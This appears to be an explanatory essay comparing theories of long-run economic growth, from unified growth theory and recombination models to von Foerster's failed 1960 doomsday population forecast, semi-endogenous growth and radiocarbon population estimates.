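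In *Shrinking Economies Don’t Innovate*, Hanson still holds that growth has been roughly exponential apart from a few rare jumps, but he now adds that the number of innovations depends on the size of the economy, so innovation would gradually stop if the economy kept shrinking. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, he expects world population to peak in about thirty years and then fall, which could stop innovation for centuries unless cheap human-level AI arrives first. History alone therefore no longer leads him to expect another jump, since the industrial era could end in a long decline instead.

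## The view that the Industrial Revolution was a one-time change

Hanson treats industry as the latest in a series of growth modes. Many economic historians instead see the Industrial Revolution as a one-time change in how economies grow, with no real precedent. They disagree about what changed and why.

Garfinkel contrasts two explanations of the fast growth after 1800. In the first, which he calls stable dynamics, growth accelerated continuously, driven by the same forces from the first farming until the twentieth century. In the other, a phase transition, a barrier to growth fell or a new feedback loop began, and the economy moved fairly quickly from slow growth to fast. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* concludes that a one-off transition is at least as consistent with the evidence as a long hyperbolic trend. Garfinkel leans towards the transition, though he admits it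 is vaguer and less elegant.

He adds that most prominent economic historians seem to share this view. One of them, Joel Mokyr, argues that earlier breakthroughs such as the water mill, the horse collar and the printing press often transformed one industry, after which progress slowed or stopped, whereas the eighteenth-century advances in cotton, iron and steam led to a stream of inventions that has never stopped. Historians can study from records how one invention led to another, so their agreement on that point is useful evidence. It is weaker evidence about world growth rates before 1500, for which they have the same poor figures as everyone else.

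### What might have held growth back

Energy is one candidate for the barrier. Before the large-scale use of coal, nearly all the energy people used came from plants, which they ate, fed to animals or burned. Wind and water turned mills, but nobody could store that power or carry it elsewhere. Using much more energy per person therefore required much more land for crops, pasture and woodland, until fossil fuels removed the limit. The fixed supply of land also held back farming directly, but it hardly affects manufacturing.

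Bad institutions can have a similar effect. Garfinkel notes that South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of their history, although the two countries had much else in common. He suggests that before 1800 every country may have faced barriers that only some face now. Although the Korean example shows that institutions can hold a country back for decades, it does not show that they held back the whole world for ten thousand years.

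### Schooling and smaller families

Unified growth theory, which the economist Oded Galor developed with several colleagues, tries to explain both the long stagnation and modern growth with a single model. In *Unified Growth Theory*, Galor (2025) compares the shift from one to the other to heating a kettle, in which the water looks calm as it warms, then boils at a critical temperature. In his account, the forces behind the Industrial Revolution had been building since the beginning of human history, so he rejects the idea that it was a shock from outside the system.

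Galor and Weil (1997), in *Population, Technology, and Growth*, describe an economy in which parents choose how many children to have and how much schooling to give them. Three relationships do most of the work:

growth rate of technology = g(e, L)

schooling = 0 if technology grows more slowly than a threshold ĝ; above ĝ, faster growth brings more schooling

children per parent = share of time spent on children / (τ₁ + τ₂ × schooling)

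In the first line, e is the schooling of current workers and L is the population. Technology improves faster when there are more people or when they are better educated, and it improves a little even if nobody has been to school.

The threshold for schooling comes from an argument by the economist Theodore Schultz. Children learn all they need by watching their parents when farming methods stay the same for generations. But when methods change quickly, the parents' experience becomes less useful and the ability to judge new methods becomes more useful. Galor and Weil cite evidence from India, where school enrolment rose in response to the new crop varieties of the green revolution.

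In the last line, τ₁ is the share of a parent's time that each child takes up regardless of schooling, and τ₂ is the extra time for each unit of schooling. Very poor parents have to spend most of their time earning enough to survive, so a higher income lets them raise more children. Above a certain income, parents spend a fixed share of their time on children, so more schooling per child means fewer children.

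The table gives an invented example in which each parent needs $400 a year to survive and spends at most 20% of their time on children. Each child in the model has one parent, so one child per parent keeps the population steady.

| Stage | Income from full-time work | Time spent on children | Time each child takes | Children per parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before industry, no schooling | $444 | 10% | 10% | 1.0 |
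| Early industry, a little schooling | $500 | 20% | 12.5% | 1.6 |
| Later, much more schooling | $1,000 | 20% | 20% | 1.0 |

Income rises throughout, but population growth rises and then falls, as it did in the demographic transition.

For thousands of years, the population in this model is too small for technological progress to reach the threshold rate ĝ. Nobody goes to school, and better techniques only feed more people. But the growing population gradually speeds up progress until it passes the threshold. Parents then begin to educate their children, and educated workers improve technology faster, which makes education more valuable. The old steady state no longer exists, so the economy cannot return to it. Income per person keeps rising because technology now grows faster than population.

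At intermediate population sizes, the model has two stable states, one poor and uneducated and the other rich and educated. An economy that starts poor stays poor unless a large shock moves it. Galor and Weil do not pursue this possibility, but it means that a century of good luck could have made the take-off happen earlier.

The history of schooling and births in England broadly fits the later part of this story. People born in England and Wales between 1801 and 1805 had 2.3 years of schooling on average, those born in the early 1850s had 5.2, and those born around 1900 had 9.1. Births per 1,000 English women aged 15 to 44 fell from 154 a year in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the twentieth century. However, most of the rise in schooling came after industrialisation had begun, so schooling is a better explanation of why incomes kept rising than of why they started to rise. France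 is also a difficulty, because its birth rate began to fall in the mid-eighteenth century, almost a century before the rest of Western Europe. Galor notes that scholars widely attribute this early decline to culture, and he attributes the later French decline, after 1870, mostly to technology.

### A technology that does not need land

Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, explain the same transition without schooling and without any effect of population on invention. People in their model can make the same good in two ways, on a farm or in a factory:

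farm output = A₁ × K^0.1 × N^0.6 × L^0.3

factory output = A₂ × K^0.4 × N^0.6

K is capital, N is the number of workers and L is land. A₁ and A₂ measure the productivity of the two methods. Factories need only capital and labour, while farms also need land, which is fixed in quantity. A₁ and A₂ grow at constant rates that the model does not explain.

At first only farms operate, and population growth keeps wages constant. A factory is worth running only if

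A₂ > (r / 0.4)^0.4 × (w / 0.6)^0.6

where w is the wage and r is the cost of renting capital. The right-hand side is the cost of the labour and capital needed to make one unit of output when A₂ is 1. If that cost is 100, factories lose money when A₂ is 99 and make money when it is 101. In the farming economy w and r stay the same, so the right-hand side does too. If A₂ keeps rising, it must eventually pass the threshold, which is why Hansen and Prescott call the transition "inevitable".

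After that, workers and capital move into factories. The shift takes three generations of 35 years each, and by the end farms use less than 1% of both. Land no longer limits output, and income per person settles into steady growth of about 2% a year. The model also predicts that land loses value relative to output. American farmland fell in value from 88% of a year's GDP in 1870 to 9% in 1990.

The model's main weakness is its assumption about factory productivity. Hansen and Prescott chose a growth rate equivalent to 1.2% a year to match growth after the Second World War, and they apply it even before anyone has built a factory. At that rate, factory productivity would have risen 150,000-fold in the thousand years before the take-off, while nobody was using factories. A slower rate would still lead to a transition, but the model would not explain why productivity later grew as fast as it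 did. Like Hanson's hypothetical small sector that doubles every 15 years, the model shows how a fast-growing sector could stay hidden but does not explain what caused its growth.

The model doesn't explain the demographic transition either. Hansen and Prescott used historical data to set how population growth rises and then falls as income increases.

### Recombining old inventions

A third kind of model produces a sudden rise from a process that never changes. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, assume that people invent by tinkering, either modifying one existing good or combining several. The aeroplane, for example, combined the glider with the internal combustion engine. Each possible combination has a small, fixed chance of producing something useful:

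new goods per period = P × (α₁ × single goods + α₂ × pairs + α₃ × threes + α₄ × fours)

P sets the general chance of success, and the α terms make larger combinations less likely to work. The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of goods.

| Goods | Pairs | Threes | Fours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 210 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 4,845 |
| 40 | 780 | 9,880 | 91,390 |
| 80 | 3,160 | 82,160 | 1,581,580 |

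Once combinations of four dominate, the number of new goods rises roughly with the fourth power of the number of existing goods, and each doubling takes about an eighth as long as the one before. If one doubling takes 1,750 years, the next three take about 220, 27 and 3 years. On a graph, this looks like a long flat stretch followed by an almost vertical rise.

Koppl and colleagues use the model to argue that the Industrial Revolution needed no special cause. They list many proposed causes, including Calvinism, the exploitation of workers, the institutions that followed England's Glorious Revolution of 1688 and a new respect for commerce. They think the take-off could have happened at another time or place, and that it happened in England largely by accident. In the model, rulers who seize inventors' gains lower P and delay the take-off, but it still happens eventually with probability one.

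The model can reproduce world output since 1 CE, but this is a weak test because actual population figures are among its inputs. More seriously, Kremer had already rejected an equation of this form because it implies a large acceleration after the Second World War that did not happen. Recombination may still be part of how invention works, but something must have slowed it down.

The model also does not fit neatly among theories of a one-time change. Its graph bends sharply even though its rules stay the same throughout, so a sharp bend does not imply that the rules changed. In the feedback formula, the number of goods eventually grows with a B of 3, which is much stronger acceleration than Kremer or Roodman estimated.

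### Knowledge, wages and coal in Britain

Historians usually start from the fact that industrialisation began in Britain. *Engines of Growth and Inequality in the Wealth of Nations* (Galor, 2026) summarises Mokyr's explanation, which depends on two kinds of knowledge. Propositional knowledge is knowing how nature works, and prescriptive knowledge is knowing how to make or do something. The two became more closely linked during the Scientific Revolution and the Enlightenment, as scientific understanding helped people find better techniques and practical experiments improved the science. Britain also had skilled mechanics who could turn designs into working machines, and institutions that made it harder for established interests to block them.

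Galor replies that major inventions before industrialization failed to bring lasting growth largely because population growth absorbed the gains. He and Mokyr disagree partly about what needs explaining, since Mokyr is explaining why invention continued and Galor is explaining why income per person rose. In a Malthusian economy, invention can continue without raising income per person for long.

The historian Robert Allen puts more weight on prices. British labour was expensive and coal was cheap, so it paid to invent and use machines that replaced workers. Higher productivity then raised wages, which made further labour-saving machines worth inventing. In countries with cheap labour and expensive fuel, the same machines would have lost money.

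The economists Bruno Caprettini, Alex Trew and Hans-Joachim Voth recently tested whether scarce labour led farmers to adopt machines. They used the wars with France between 1793 and 1815, when the Royal Navy grew from about 16,000 sailors to 150,000 (Smith 2026, *Labor shortages and industrial advancement*). Warships needed deep water to anchor, so recruiters reached some coastal parishes more easily than others. Recruitment therefore created differences in labour supply that local economic conditions had not caused. The economists compared places equally far from the coast but at different distances from deep water, and counted nearly 4,900 farm machines in newspaper advertisements for farm sales.

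Places that lost more men to the navy had more labour-saving machines, such as threshers, but not noticeably more machines of other kinds. A one-standard-deviation increase in naval recruitment raised the number of labour-saving machines by 0.6 to 1.0 standard deviations. The effect was larger where mechanical skills were more common, so the results support both Allen and Mokyr. But they concern the use of farm machines within Britain after industrialisation had begun, so they do not show that high wages caused the original inventions or explain why other countries lacked them.

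### Whether the change was bound to come

These explanations differ most on whether the transition was inevitable. In Hansen and Prescott's model, it must happen as long as productivity keeps rising. It is also inevitable under recombination, and under unified growth theory if population keeps growing until technology passes the threshold. It is not inevitable in Mokyr's and Allen's explanations, because a world without Europe's scientific culture, or without expensive labour near cheap coal, might have stayed poor for much longer.

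Jones's *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (2001) takes a position in between. His model includes Kremer's feedback between people and ideas, but the number of people who work on ideas also depends on how well society rewards them. He represents property rights by the share of output that goes to inventors. In his simulation, the rise in this share is arguably the most important factor in the transition to modern growth, and with less favourable institutions the take-off could have come more than 300 years later. Population growth therefore made a take-off likely at some point, but its timing depended largely on institutions. Nobody has measured inventors' share of output over most of history, so the estimated delay depends heavily on the simulation.

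The models that make the change certain do so by assuming away long periods of stagnant or declining technology, such as Tasmania's. A theory in which the take-off is inevitable can still allow chance to affect the details. Galor and Weil suggest that grain imports and emigration to the Americas may have been crucial to Europe in the nineteenth century, because they relieved pressure on land after incomes had started to rise but before birth rates fell. Hansen and Prescott suggest that China may have had more usable knowledge than England, but that Chinese institutions and policies delayed its use.

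### How much the theory relies on population size

Unified growth theory includes a long acceleration in growth and adds a tipping point. In its first equation, technology grows faster when population is larger, which is also Kremer's main assumption. Both theories therefore imply that population growth sped up slowly over thousands of years before the take-off. In Galor's kettle analogy, this acceleration corresponds to the water getting hotter before it boils.

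Different versions of the one-time change therefore need different tests. Clear evidence that growth sped up between the start of farming and 1500 would count against Hansen and Prescott's model, in which population grows by a constant 0.3% a year until factories appear, but it would match the prediction of Galor's unified growth theory. A flat growth rate over those millennia would favour models like Hansen and Prescott's and weaken the case for both Kremer's model and Galor's theory.

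Like Kremer's model, unified growth theory has difficulty explaining when and where modern growth began. The economist Daron Acemoglu raises this objection against all existing theories based on scale. Its proponents reply that institutions, culture and geography made the process run at different speeds in different places. This is plausible, but it means that factors outside the core model account for much of Britain's lead.

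Two variants rely less on population. Galor and Weil point out that if the value of education rose with the level of technology rather than its rate of change, growth would take off even if the population stayed constant. They prefer their own version partly because some machines of the Industrial Revolution reduced the need for skill.

In the other variant, which Galor developed with Omer Moav, the make-up of the population changes. Parents who invested more in each child had higher incomes and eventually more descendants, so the inclination to educate children spread and technological progress sped up. As evidence, Galor cites records of nearly half a million descendants of European settlers in Quebec between 1608 and 1800. The founders with the most descendants after four generations had moderately sized families, not the largest ones. This supports the claim that smaller families could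 leave more descendants, but it does not show that parents passed on their preferences or that the spread of such preferences sped up invention.

### What the theories imply about another break

In Hansen and Prescott's model, income per person grows at a constant rate indefinitely once factories have replaced farms. Another break in the growth rate would require a third technology that removed a limit as important as land, and nothing in the growth record before 1800 would help predict when it might arrive.

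In unified growth theory, schooling and technological progress settle at constant rates if population stays constant. Both continue to speed up if population keeps growing, and both slow down if it shrinks. Galor and Weil note that Jones's version of the equation would instead tie the growth rate of technology to that of population, which allows steady growth while population is rising. Under either version, falling birth rates are a reason to expect slower progress, though Galor now argues that better education and AI could offset them.

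The combinatorial model implies ever faster growth, because each new good adds to the stock that people can combine. Koppl and colleagues raise the possibility of a singularity around 2050, but cite von Foerster's failed prediction as a warning against alarm. A reader of Garfinkel's essay proposed instead that the number of transformative inventions is finite and that people made most of them in the last two centuries. Output would then follow an S-shaped curve, and growth would fall back towards zero.

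Mokyr's and Allen's explanations do not yield a forecast of this kind. On Mokyr's account, another break would probably require as large a change in how people produce and apply knowledge as the one that began with the Scientific Revolution. Allen's account suggests that it would depend on prices, particularly on whether something cheap could replace expensive labour in many more kinds of work.

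## The view that steady modern growth is the better guide

Another option is to forecast from the last 150 years alone. Census takers and statisticians measured much of this period directly, so the growth rates don't depend on round numbers in an atlas. The leading economy's growth rate has hardly changed over that time, and higher output no longer leads to a larger population, a link that may have driven the earlier acceleration. Halperin describes forecasting growth as a choice between anchoring to the steady 150 years and anchoring to the long acceleration, and leaves the choice open.

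### Two percent a year in the United States

Growth of 2% a year for 150 years has made the average American about 20 times as rich. On Halperin's graph, the Great Depression is only a temporary dip, and none of the period's great inventions raised the trend. Just keeping growth at 2% seems to require a steady supply of major inventions, so another one is no reason to expect a higher rate.

The American record also rules out strong feedback from a rich country's income to its own growth. Suppose American income was growing by 2% a year in 1876, and its growth rate then rose with income as strongly as Roodman estimates for world output (B = 0.55). Income would have become infinite after 1 / (0.55 × 0.02), or about 91 years, in 1967. This doesn't refute Roodman's model, because his estimate concerns the whole world and Americans use ideas from everywhere.

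Using the United States to represent the frontier makes growth there look a little steadier than it was. Britain was richer in the 1870s, so early American growth included some catching up. Other rich countries had deeper slumps and faster booms.

World output is a better test of the feedback theories. Its growth has slowed since the 1960s, which is why the latest points in Roodman's test are so low. Part of the recent growth comes from China and other poorer countries catching up, which Roodman accepts can't go on indefinitely.

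### The forecast of infinite population

The most famous extrapolation of the long acceleration concerned population. In November 1960 von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in the journal *Science*. They argued that people, unlike crowded animals, can communicate and work together against nature, so a larger population may cope better with its environment. They let the growth rate rise with population, N:

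growth rate of N = a × N^(1/k)

The solution is

N = K / (years left)^k

where "years left" is the time until the population becomes infinite. They fitted this curve to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. The best fit had K = 179 billion, k = 0.99 and a final date of 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. In the terms used for economic growth, the feedback exponent B is 1/k, or 1.01, which is almost exactly hyperbolic.

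The formula's typical error was only about 7%, but its match for ancient times depended on low population estimates. It gives about 95 million people in 1 CE, little more than half of McEvedy and Jones's figure of 170 million, which is itself low.

The exact day was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen points out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday (Gibbs, 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*). The historian Alan MacEachern adds that von Foerster had trained as a magician and defended the paper against its critics with a straight face (MacEachern, 2026, *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*). MacEachern also sees a serious argument in the paper. Von Foerster worked in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves, and he thought technology would keep people from starving. Since hunger would not limit their numbers, people would have to do so deliberately.

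The forecast annoyed demographers. One obvious flaw was that a population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026) relays an account in which the public health expert Harold Dorn predicted in 1962 that events would prove the forecast unreliable in record time.

It lasted much longer than Dorn expected. The systems theorist Stuart Umpleby lists follow-ups in *Science*, including "Is Doomsday on Target?" from 1975 and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" from 1987. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the mathematician Brad Willms says population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, about halfway to the final date. The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates.

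| Year | Population from the formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Growth over the next ten years, formula (% a year) | Growth over the next ten years, actual (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 8.9 | 1.2 |
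| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | – | – |

Actual population growth peaked in 1968 and was clearly below the formula's rate in the 1980s. Accounts of the forecast usually say it was right until the early 1990s, but that is true only of the number of people, not of the growth rate, which the theory was meant to explain. Population stayed ahead of the forecast until then only because it had grown faster than the formula in the 1960s. Anyone who checked only population totals would have noticed the failure more than ten years late.

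The formula gives a population of about 200 billion for the start of 2026. The actual population was around 8.3 billion, according to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026).

### Why population growth slowed

Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster did not allow for the possibility that people would choose to have fewer children. The paper did consider lower birth rates, but as something a society would have to arrange. It proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would halve the birth rate and bring the average family down to just over two children. The world's birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960 (Shendruk, 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*). Some governments restricted births, most severely in China, but birth rates also fell in most countries that did not.

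This fall is the second half of the demographic transition, and it broke the last link in Kremer's feedback loop. Ideas still raise output, but the gains now raise income per person instead of speeding up population growth.

The change is recent enough that researchers disagree about how to extend the curve. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) repeated the 1960 exercise with data up to 2023 and found that hyperbolic growth fits the period from 1700 to 2000 and points to a singularity in 2030. To describe the slowdown since 2000, he used a formula from quantum physics that turns the singularity into a smooth peak of 8.23 billion people in the same year. This forecast already looks wrong. United Nations figures put the population above that level in 2026, growing by 0.83% a year, about twice the rate on his curve. His World Bank figures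 are slightly lower, but not by enough to explain the difference in growth. The formula doesn't include births or deaths, so there was little reason to expect the decline to mirror the rise.

Demographers' forecasts also differ widely. In 2024 the United Nations expected world population to peak at 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a co-author expect a peak of 9 billion in 2056, according to Red Star News's *Global fertility may fall below replacement level for the first time in 2026* (2026). They estimate that women now have about 2.2 children on average, or slightly fewer, and find that the long-term trend in fertility is still downward in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of levelling off in any of them.

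Slower population growth does not by itself explain why technology stopped accelerating. The world has well over twice as many people as in 1968. In Kremer's simple model, where each person improves technology by a fixed percentage, technological progress should now be more than twice as fast as it was then. Frontier growth has not sped up, so each person's contribution must have become smaller.

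### Steady growth when ideas get harder to find

Semi-endogenous growth theory, which Charles Jones developed in the 1990s, explains steady growth by assuming that ideas get harder to find. It uses the same equation for ideas that Kremer adopted, with the number of researchers, R, in place of the whole population:

yearly increase in A = g × R^ψ × A^φ

As before, A is the level of technology, ψ reflects the effect of more researchers and φ the effect of existing technology. Dividing both sides by A gives

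growth rate of A = g × R^ψ / A^(1−φ)

If φ is below 1, the denominator rises as technology improves, which slows growth. More researchers raise the numerator. Growth is steady only when the two rise at the same percentage rate. If the number of researchers grows at a rate n, the numerator grows at ψ × n, and the denominator grows at (1−φ) times the growth rate of A. Setting these equal gives

steady growth rate of A = ψ × n / (1−φ)

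An economy's growth moves towards this rate over time. If technology is growing faster than this, the denominator grows faster than the numerator and growth slows. If it is growing more slowly, the numerator grows faster and growth speeds up.

For example, suppose φ = 0 and 100 researchers add one unit of technology a year. When the level of technology is 100, it grows by 1% a year. When the level reaches 200, the same 100 researchers produce only 0.5% growth, and it takes 200 researchers to restore 1%. With a fixed number of researchers, technology would keep improving, but by a smaller percentage each year.

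The table shows the steady growth rate for three values of φ, with ψ equal to 1. The last column shows how much a one-time doubling of the number of researchers eventually raises the level of technology, if that number then keeps growing at its old rate.

| Value of φ | Growth of technology if researchers increase by 1% a year | Eventual gain from doubling the number of researchers |
|---|---|---|
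| 0.5 | 2% a year | 4-fold |
| 0 | 1% a year | 2-fold |
| −2.1 | 0.32% a year | 1.25-fold |

In each row, doubling research effort once raises growth for a while and leaves the level of technology permanently higher, but the growth rate eventually returns to where it was. This could explain why so many changes in policy, education and research spending have had no lasting effect on the American growth rate.

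### How fast research productivity has fallen

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues. They defined research productivity as the percentage growth in an economy's productivity divided by the effective number of researchers. They estimated that number by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. By these measures, American research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

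The estimate of −2.1 for φ comes from their data. Research effort in those data grew by 4.3% a year, so the formula for steady growth gives 4.3 / 3.1, or about 1.4% a year. That is close to the actual growth of American productivity after the Second World War, but the agreement is not independent evidence, because the estimate of φ comes from much the same figures.

A critique by Alexey Guzey and colleagues (2021), cited in Philippon's *Additive Growth* (2022), found that the size of the fall in research productivity depends on which productivity measure is used, and that many productivity series do not grow exponentially in the first place. This matters because the 2020 study's benchmark is that a constant number of researchers produces constant percentage growth. If each researcher instead adds a fixed amount, measured research productivity will fall even though nobody has become less effective.

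The objection makes the fall in research productivity smaller but doesn't remove it. If productivity has risen by the same absolute amount every year since the 1930s, then with 23 times the research effort, each unit of effort now adds about one twenty-third as much as it did then. Some of that effort may have gone into products whose benefits the productivity statistics miss, but that error would have to be very large to account for the whole difference.

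Under this theory, the growth of the last 150 years also looks less like a long-run steady state. Research effort grew by 4.3% a year while the American population grew by little more than 1%, because a rising share of people and spending went into research. That share can't rise forever. If research effort eventually grew only as fast as a population growing by 1% a year, productivity growth at φ = −2.1 would fall from 1.4% to 0.32% a year. Ideas cross borders, so researchers in China, India and other countries can delay this slowdown, but not prevent it. If the 2020 results are right, growth should therefore fall below its past average in the long run unless something other than human researchers starts producing ideas.

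### Growth with a shrinking population

Jones took up the case of a falling population in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022). If the number of researchers falls along with it, say by 0.5% a year, all the research that anyone will ever do from now on adds up to a finite amount. The sum is today's yearly effort divided by 0.005, or 200 years of work at the present rate. Technology can then improve only by a limited amount, however long people wait:

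final level / today's level = [1 + (1−φ) × g₀ / d]^(1/(1−φ))

Here g₀ is today's growth rate of technology, d is the yearly rate at which the number of researchers falls, and ψ is again 1. If technology is growing by 1% a year today and φ is 0, each of the 200 years of work adds 1% of today's level, so technology ends up three times as advanced as now. If φ is −2.1, later ideas take more work to find, so technology ends up only 1.9 times as advanced. Even in the simple model, where φ is 1 and ideas don't get harder to find, technology levels off at 7.4 times today's level.

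If the population is instead stable and φ is below 1, growth slows towards zero, but technology keeps improving without limit. A small difference in birth rates can therefore decide whether living standards rise forever or level off while the population slowly shrinks towards zero.

This result depends on the population declining indefinitely. The population has not started to shrink, and a fall of 0.5% a year would take about 140 years to halve it. Birth rates might recover in that time, or a larger share of people might do research. The model is a better guide to whether a falling population speeds or slows growth than to living standards in any particular century.

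### Growth by constant amounts

Philippon questions whether steady growth was ever exponential. He studied total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain, and compared two rules:

exponential: next year's productivity = this year's × (1 + g)

additive: next year's productivity = this year's + b

If productivity in 1947 is set at 1, the additive rule with b = 0.0245 describes US productivity well up to 2019. The first year's gain is 2.45%. After about 40 years productivity has doubled, so the same gain is about 1.2%, and by 2019 it is 0.9%. On this view, the productivity slowdown that economists describe occurs because a constant gain is a shrinking percentage of a growing total.

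Philippon tests how well each rule forecasts productivity, which is more demanding than fitting a line to past data. He fits both rules to the figures from 1947 to 1983 and uses them to predict productivity up to 2019. Both fit the earlier period about equally well, but the additive forecast stays close to the actual path while the exponential forecast ends up far too high. For 23 countries between 1890 and 2019, he also uses the trend up to each date to predict productivity ten years later. The additive rule does better in every country, and the exponential rule's errors are 30% to 60% larger.

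Under the additive rule, income can rise faster than in a straight line, because higher productivity makes it worth investing in more machines and buildings, which raise output further. In Philippon's model, output per hour rises with productivity to the power 1/0.7, or about 1.43. On these numbers, output per hour would have grown by about 3.5% a year in 1947 and 1.3% in 2019, and would grow by 0.9% in 2060. The growth rate falls towards zero even though the yearly gains in dollars keep getting larger.

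This is easier to reconcile with 150 years of 2% growth than it looks. Philippon finds that the size of yearly productivity gains in the United States changed once after 1890, when it rose around 1930, after the widespread adoption of electricity. Growth that slows, jumps, and then slows again can look very much like a straight line on a logarithmic scale. He shows that even 130 years of data on income per person fit both rules well. The smooth American trend is therefore weaker evidence for permanent 2% growth than it appears.

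The additive rule has its own weaknesses. In one of the two main American series, which adjusts for workers' education, even the absolute gains get somewhat smaller in recent decades. More importantly, the rule holds only between breaks. Philippon finds earlier breaks in British data between 1650 and 1700 and around 1830, and these account for most of the upward bend in the historical series. He links the breaks to technologies with uses throughout the economy. A forecast of slowing growth therefore assumes that no comparable technology is about to arrive, and the additive rule can't show whether that assumption is right. This makes the rule more like Hanson's growth modes than a theory of permanent steady growth.

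### Whether the slowdown is only a pause

Defenders of continuous acceleration reply that the past century shows only how an economy behaves when higher output does not lead to more people who can produce ideas. It does not show what would happen if output could pay for something else that produced them, such as machines that did researchers' work. The theory of semi-endogenous growth supports this reply, since R in its equation can stand for anything that does research. If R began to rise with output again, the same equation that now gives steady growth could give acceleration.

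Roodman adds that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment. This argument is weaker, because the data from before 1800 are too poor to show how long or deep those slowdowns were. Population growth also eventually resumed after each one because the Malthusian link still held. The present slowdown has a different cause, so past recoveries from plague or famine are weak evidence that it will end.

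People who favor the steady period respond that it is the only one with precise data, and that machines took over human work on a large scale during it without moving American growth off its trend for long. Anyone who expects the next machine to cause a lasting departure from the trend needs evidence about that machine, because the recent growth figures show no sign of one.

However, a precise estimate of the growth rate doesn't show what would change it. The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted by Slashdot, calls the failed population forecast a lesson in "the dangers of extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances". Circumstances were exceptional in 1960 because death rates had fallen quickly while birth rates in much of the world were still high. The last 150 years have been exceptional too, because population grew, schooling expanded rapidly and research effort rose far faster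 than population. If these trends fade and nothing replaces them, growth is more likely to fall below 2% than to stay at that rate.

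## Whether growth sped up between the first farming and 1500

The readings' predictions first differ for the millennia before 1500. If growth depends on the number of people, as Kremer and Roodman argue, the growth rate should have risen many times over as the population grew about a hundredfold. Hanson's growth modes imply one rise when farming overtook hunting, then steady growth of about 0.08% a year until industry began to matter. Hansen and Prescott's model has steady growth throughout, while Galor's theory, like Kremer's, has a slow acceleration. The steady-growth reading makes no prediction for this period.

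Kremer's population figures rise from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 425 million in 1500, an average growth rate of 0.041% a year. The table shows smooth paths between these two totals for different values of B, the feedback exponent.

| B | Growth in 10,000 BCE (% a year) | Growth in 1500 (% a year) | Population in 1 CE (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exponential) | 0.041 | 0.041 | 231 |
| 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.067 | 170 |
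| 0.56 (Roodman's estimate for population) | 0.014 | 0.20 | 75 |
| 1 (Kremer's simple model) | 0.009 | 0.92 | 29 |

Kremer's figure for 1 CE, 170 million, lies on the path with a B of 0.2, so even his data show only weak acceleration before 1500. Deevey's low figure of 133 million is still far above the figures in the last two rows. In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel reports a similar result from fitting the same formula to population up to 1700. His range for B is about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero.

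Shocks can move a real population off its smooth path, and a defender of strong feedback has to assume that they raised the population well above that path before 1 CE or held it back afterwards. But an ordinary error in the figure for 1 CE could move it from the second row to the first, so evidence from outside the population tables matters more.

### How radiocarbon dates become a population curve

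Plants and animals absorb radioactive carbon-14 while they live, and it decays at a known rate after they die. Laboratories can therefore date charcoal, bones and nutshells from old campsites and villages. Archaeologists assume that more people leave more of these remains, so the number of dated items from each century should rise and fall with population.

Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, applied this method to Wyoming and Colorado. They collected 7,986 dates and dropped 86 with measurement errors above 300 years. Because the amount of carbon-14 in the air has varied, each measurement matches a range of calendar years, some more probable than others. They added up these probabilities for all 7,900 remaining dates. The height of the resulting curve indicates the population's size relative to other times,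 but not the number of people.

Older remains have had longer to rot or wash away, so the next step is to correct for this loss. In the formula that Zahid and colleagues use, the share of remains that survive falls with their age, t, in proportion to

1 / (t + 2,176)^1.39

Remains from 13,000 years ago are then 42% as likely to survive as remains from 6,000 years ago. Without the correction, the region's estimated growth over those 7,000 years would be about 0.053% a year instead of 0.041%.

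The correction matters more for acceleration than for average growth because it gets larger toward the present. It lowers the measured growth rate by 0.010 percentage points 12,000 years ago, 0.027 points 3,000 years ago and 0.044 points 1,000 years ago. The later corrections are about as large as the growth rates archaeologists are trying to measure. Correcting too much can therefore hide a real acceleration, while correcting too little can make growth seem to speed up when it didn't.

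According to *Dendrochronological dates confirm a Late Prehistoric population decline in the American Southwest*, the archaeologist John Rick identified three biases, one of which is the loss of datable material over time. Another bias arises when people change how they live. If farmers leave twice as much datable material per person as foragers did, a shift to farming over a thousand years adds 0.07% a year to apparent growth, even if the population stays the same. *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society* cites research suggesting that dates track a society's energy use, which doesn't rise in proportion to its population.

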